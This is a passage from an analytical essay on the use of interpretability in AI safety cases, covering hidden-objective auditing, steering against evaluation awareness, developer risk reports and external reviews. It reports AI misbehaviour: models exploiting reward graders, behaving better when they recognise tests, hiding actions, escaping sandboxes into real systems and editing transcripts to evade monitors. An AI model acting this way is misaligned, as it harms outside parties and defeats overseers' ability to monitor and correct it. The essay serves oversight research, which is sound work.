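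Joshi and colleagues accept that methods can work without such guarantees, and that this may be enough for exploration. But they object that success on one set of inputs often doesn't carry over to another. Edits to a model's knowledge can stop working when someone paraphrases the question, and probes can fail on new kinds of input. Good results on a practical task support a wider conclusion only if they rule out explanations that would succeed on that task but fail on the real goal.

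Both sides are right about different uses. Results can be enough when researchers can sample the cases that a claim covers. A developer who uses a probe to detect harmful requests can collect new requests, measure the errors and retrain the probe when they rise, without settling whether features in general are directions. Nobody can sample all the harmful mechanisms that a model might contain, so the argument for enumerative safety has to rely on theory for whatever its tests don't cover.

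Judging interpretability by its results also requires comparing it with simpler methods. Barez and colleagues write that the link between mechanistic understanding and safer systems is "largely untested", and ask whether other methods could do the same safety tasks equally well. A probe that catches 95% of harmful requests adds little if a classifier that reads only the text catches the same requests.

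## How developers and reviewers have used interpretability evidence

In 2025, senior people at the leading AI developers disagreed about how soon interpretability could support a decision to release a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was among the most hopeful. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he described the long-term aim as a check-up, like an MRI scan, that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems in a model, such as tendencies to deceive people or seek power. Developers would scan a model, retrain it and scan it again, much as a doctor repeats a scan during treatment. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, although Amodei's own bet was five to ten years.

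Amodei wanted such a scan mainly because behaviour is a poor guide to deception. But according to his essay, Anthropic had found only about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the list covered at most 3% of them. Enumerative safety needs a far more complete list, though a scan for common problems could work with a much shorter one. Amodei also thought it was too early for governments to mandate such scans, because nobody knew what a law should require.

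Google DeepMind was more doubtful. In April 2025 its *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* described interpretability as "very far" from providing the confidence needed for a safety case based on understanding a model. Neel Nanda, who leads the company's interpretability team, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing was on course to become highly reliable. He still wanted developers to use both, as separate layers of defence.

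The two companies were partly applying different standards. A method that detects most problems can still miss an important one, so Anthropic could meet its 2027 goal and still be unable to show that a model has no hidden objective.

### A planted objective

Anthropic had already tried a small version of the check-up. Amodei describes an exercise in which a "red team" deliberately gave a model a flaw and several "blue teams" tried to find it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Sam Marks and others, gives the details. The red team trained the model to seek high scores from reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training. They first trained it on texts about errors that such graders make, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. Afterwards, the model also exploited errors that the training had never rewarded it for exploiting.

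Three of the four blue teams found the objective. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team, which had access to neither the weights nor the training data, failed.

The teams that used sparse autoencoders needed only one relevant latent, not a complete list. They could then check a suspicion against the model's behaviour and training data, and the different kinds of evidence supported the same conclusion.

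This makes it hard to say how much the autoencoders added. The fourth team lacked both the training data and the weights, so its failure doesn't show which of the two mattered. The exercise was also easier than a real audit, because the blue teams knew something was wrong and the training data contained texts about the errors the model exploited. If a model develops an objective by accident, its training data may not contain such texts.

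### Suppressing the recognition of a test

Later in 2025, before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used interpretability to study the model's evaluation awareness, which is its ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, its results are a poor guide to its behaviour in real use. Testers who read the model's output can detect this recognition only when the output mentions it.

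Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic steered a model against evaluation awareness. This generally means weakening a direction that is active when a model recognises a test, then comparing the model's behaviour with and without the change.

Suppose a model sabotages its task in none of 100 ordinary runs and in ten of 100 steered runs. It may have behaved well in the ordinary runs because it recognised the test. But the steering may also have damaged its judgement in general, or the steering direction may represent something other than recognition of the test, such as caution. Steering along random directions of the same length and checking the steered model's performance on ordinary tasks both help to rule out general damage. If the steering changes nothing, the model may still have recognised the test in a way that doesn't depend on this direction.

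The test needs only the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, and only for this one feature.

Anthropic reported in the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes its tests, that steering made misaligned behaviour more common in some scenarios. The ordinary tests had therefore made the model look somewhat better than it was, which would have been hard to show with behavioural testing alone. The researchers used the model's internals to create a new test condition, but they still observed its behaviour, so they didn't have to trust a description of a feature.

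In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, described the DeepMind team's move away from reverse-engineering after disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. The team planned to work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, choosing those where interpretability researchers have an advantage. The paper's motivating example is the steering of Sonnet 4.5. It is a good example because the steering addressed a question that mattered for a real release, and the researchers could answer it without a full account of how the model works.

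Not all of the rest of the field had moved in the same direction. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, an online survey, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people worked full-time on reverse engineering. For the entry that lists the DeepMind post and the auditing game, it estimates 30 to 60. These rough figures suggest that the older programme was still larger.

### Anthropic's first risk reports

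In October 2025 Anthropic began publishing reports on the risk that its own models might act against people's interests. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed drafts of the report. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the conclusion covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and was meant to apply to some future models.

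Anthropic published the next report, the *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. The report first considered what to expect of the model, given experience with earlier models and the incentives in training. It then relied on an alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations that had found no dangerous, coherent goals. Finally, it argued that the model could not undermine that assessment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of the report and saw an unredacted text.

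In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) made a similar assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. Its evidence included results from monitoring training and findings about three abilities a deceptive model would need: reasoning without writing the reasoning down, keeping secrets, and acting carefully and decisively. Anthropic did not believe the model had dangerous goals or could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence. However, the company had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and in rare cases earlier versions had actively hidden what they were doing.

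All of these arguments depend on an alignment assessment that the model can't fool, and a more capable model is more likely to be able to fool it. Interpretability could help most here, because a model that can write innocent-looking text may not be able to produce innocent-looking activations. But developers would have to show that a probe still works on a model that is trying to hide something.

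### A review of DeepMind's scheming case

Google DeepMind had published a safety case of its own for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with the developer's. The case has a simple structure:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks that level of stealth or sufficient awareness.
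3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

The evidence for the second step came from behavioural evaluations, in which the model attempted tasks chosen as proxies for the real abilities. The argument didn't depend on the model's goals being good, so nobody had to identify those goals among its features.

In April 2026, a team of six led by Stephen Barrett published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Each had spent about a day a week on the review for three months, using the Assurance 2.0 method. They praised DeepMind for stating its argument and some of its possible weaknesses more openly than most developers do. Their most serious objections were to the first step of that argument.

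DeepMind had supported that step with the claim that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers searched for counterexamples and found two clear ones. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses of an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty software sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Nobody in either company needed stealth, because they had access to an important system and the ordinary checks failed.

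Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so CrowdStrike is the stronger example. Both incidents were accidents, and neither shows that someone could repeatedly plan such harm without getting caught. But a misaligned model might need only one harmful change that looks like a mistake, in which case showing that it lacks exceptional stealth would not be enough to rule out severe harm.

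The reviewers also found that DeepMind had left important terms unclear. The case did not define "severe harm" or explain whether "the model" included its tools and memory. It covered "internal deployment" without specifying whether that meant a few research teams or a company with about 185,000 employees. It also did not describe what would make the argument no longer hold, although developers are working to improve several of the abilities that the case says the model lacks.

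Better interpretability would not have answered most of these objections, which concern human oversight, the setting and the meaning of the claim, but it could have helped with the second step. A model may fail a stealth test because it lacks the ability or because it is holding back, and the two failures can look the same from outside. Researchers might be able to tell them apart from the model's activations, if holding back has an internal sign they can recognise.

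### What a decision-maker has to understand

Four months later, Barrett and colleagues asked what the person who approves a deployment needs to understand. They meant that person's own grasp of the case, not a researcher's knowledge of a network's mechanisms. They worried that developers under time pressure might use AI to write safety documents that look coherent but that nobody has really understood.

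Barrett and colleagues ask decision-makers to show that they understand the decision, how others have framed it, the system in its setting, and the argument that the system is safe. Decision-makers must be able to explain each of these, reason about it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They also record what they don't understand and whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. They designed tests of understanding, but nobody had yet taken them, so we don't know whether they work.

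On this view, a decision-maker could understand a purely behavioural safety case very well, and could also approve a detailed circuit analysis without being able to question it. For example, someone who doesn't know that lists of features are incomplete will probably give too much weight to a statement such as "no deception-related feature was active". Decision-makers therefore need to see the assumptions behind interpretability evidence along with the evidence itself.

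### Investigating real incidents

In 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems while developers and government testers were evaluating their hacking skills. Investigators then had to work out why the models did this, the kind of question interpretability is supposed to help answer.

In July, agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026) points out in a personal blog post, *Unread, Not Unreadable*, that the investigators' evidence was mainly about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' written reasoning. The agents had looked for ways to alter these transcripts, and METR found successful small-scale edits in about 7% of those it evaluated.

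Henry searched METR's 91-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. METR also could not query the main model involved. Investigators can't study a model's activations unless someone saved them or can run the model again. This practical requirement is unrelated to linear features or superposition.

The incident doesn't prove that interpretability was necessary. OpenAI said its usual monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running. But the edited transcripts are a good reason to want evidence that is harder for an agent to rewrite.

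Anthropic investigated its own incidents mostly by searching text, at least at first. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real systems. That scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

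The models had been falsely told that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A separate case involved the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

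Anthropic's interpretability team contributed to both investigations. A text search can find what a model did, but judging whether it was reckless depends partly on what the model took to be real. A probe for "this is a simulation" could provide evidence about that, but it would have to work throughout a long series of actions. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found that a direction can change its meaning even within one conversation. A reading from the probe would be more convincing if the model's written reasoning and actions supported the same conclusion.

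### METR's verdict on the August report

Anthropic published its next risk report in August. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of the behaviour observed in the recent incidents.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its conclusion with eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour across the board is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and four arguments support it:

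- Earlier Anthropic models had not turned out this way.
- Training processes that Anthropic had deliberately designed to be adversarial made such misalignment seem somewhat unlikely.
- The training that these particular models received was somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- The alignment assessment made it unlikely.

Interpretability evidence would fit most naturally into the alignment assessment, so the claim could still hold if that evidence turned out to be worthless, though it would have less support. Other claims concern monitoring and the chance of stopping harm in time, and good evidence about a model's features would not establish them. The report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. Lindsey's team had tried to address this problem by steering.

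Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

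METR's review was fairly light. It worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so Jurkovic and colleagues judged Anthropic's account of its evidence and did not repeat its experiments. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions.

Their main reason for agreeing was that the models' limited capability makes harm unlikely. Behavioural tests can support this without any reading of a model's internals, as long as the models aren't hiding what they can do. But this reason will weaken as models improve, and Anthropic was already making heavy internal use of an unreleased model that it considered a noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for many tasks. Once the reason no longer holds, the argument will have to rely more on safeguards and on evidence about what models are trying to do.

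### Reasoning that models don't write down

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved closer to DeepMind's position. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained in December that the team had long focused mainly on understanding networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now gives more attention to work that could help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months, including detecting misaligned reasoning that models don't express and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

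One reason for the change is that written reasoning may become less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, text-based monitors will miss more, which will make activation-based monitors more valuable.

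A probe that reads activations can be wrong for different reasons than a monitor that reads text, so each can catch some of the other's mistakes. This is the best current argument for treating interpretability as a separate line of evidence before there is a complete theory of features.

But researchers often rely on text and behaviour to check what they find inside a model. To measure how well a probe detects hidden reasoning, they need examples in which they know what the model was really doing, and reading the model's written reasoning is one of the easiest ways to get them. As models write down less of their reasoning, such examples will become harder to find. Planted objectives like the one in the auditing game can only partly replace these examples, because planted objectives may be easier to detect than accidental ones.
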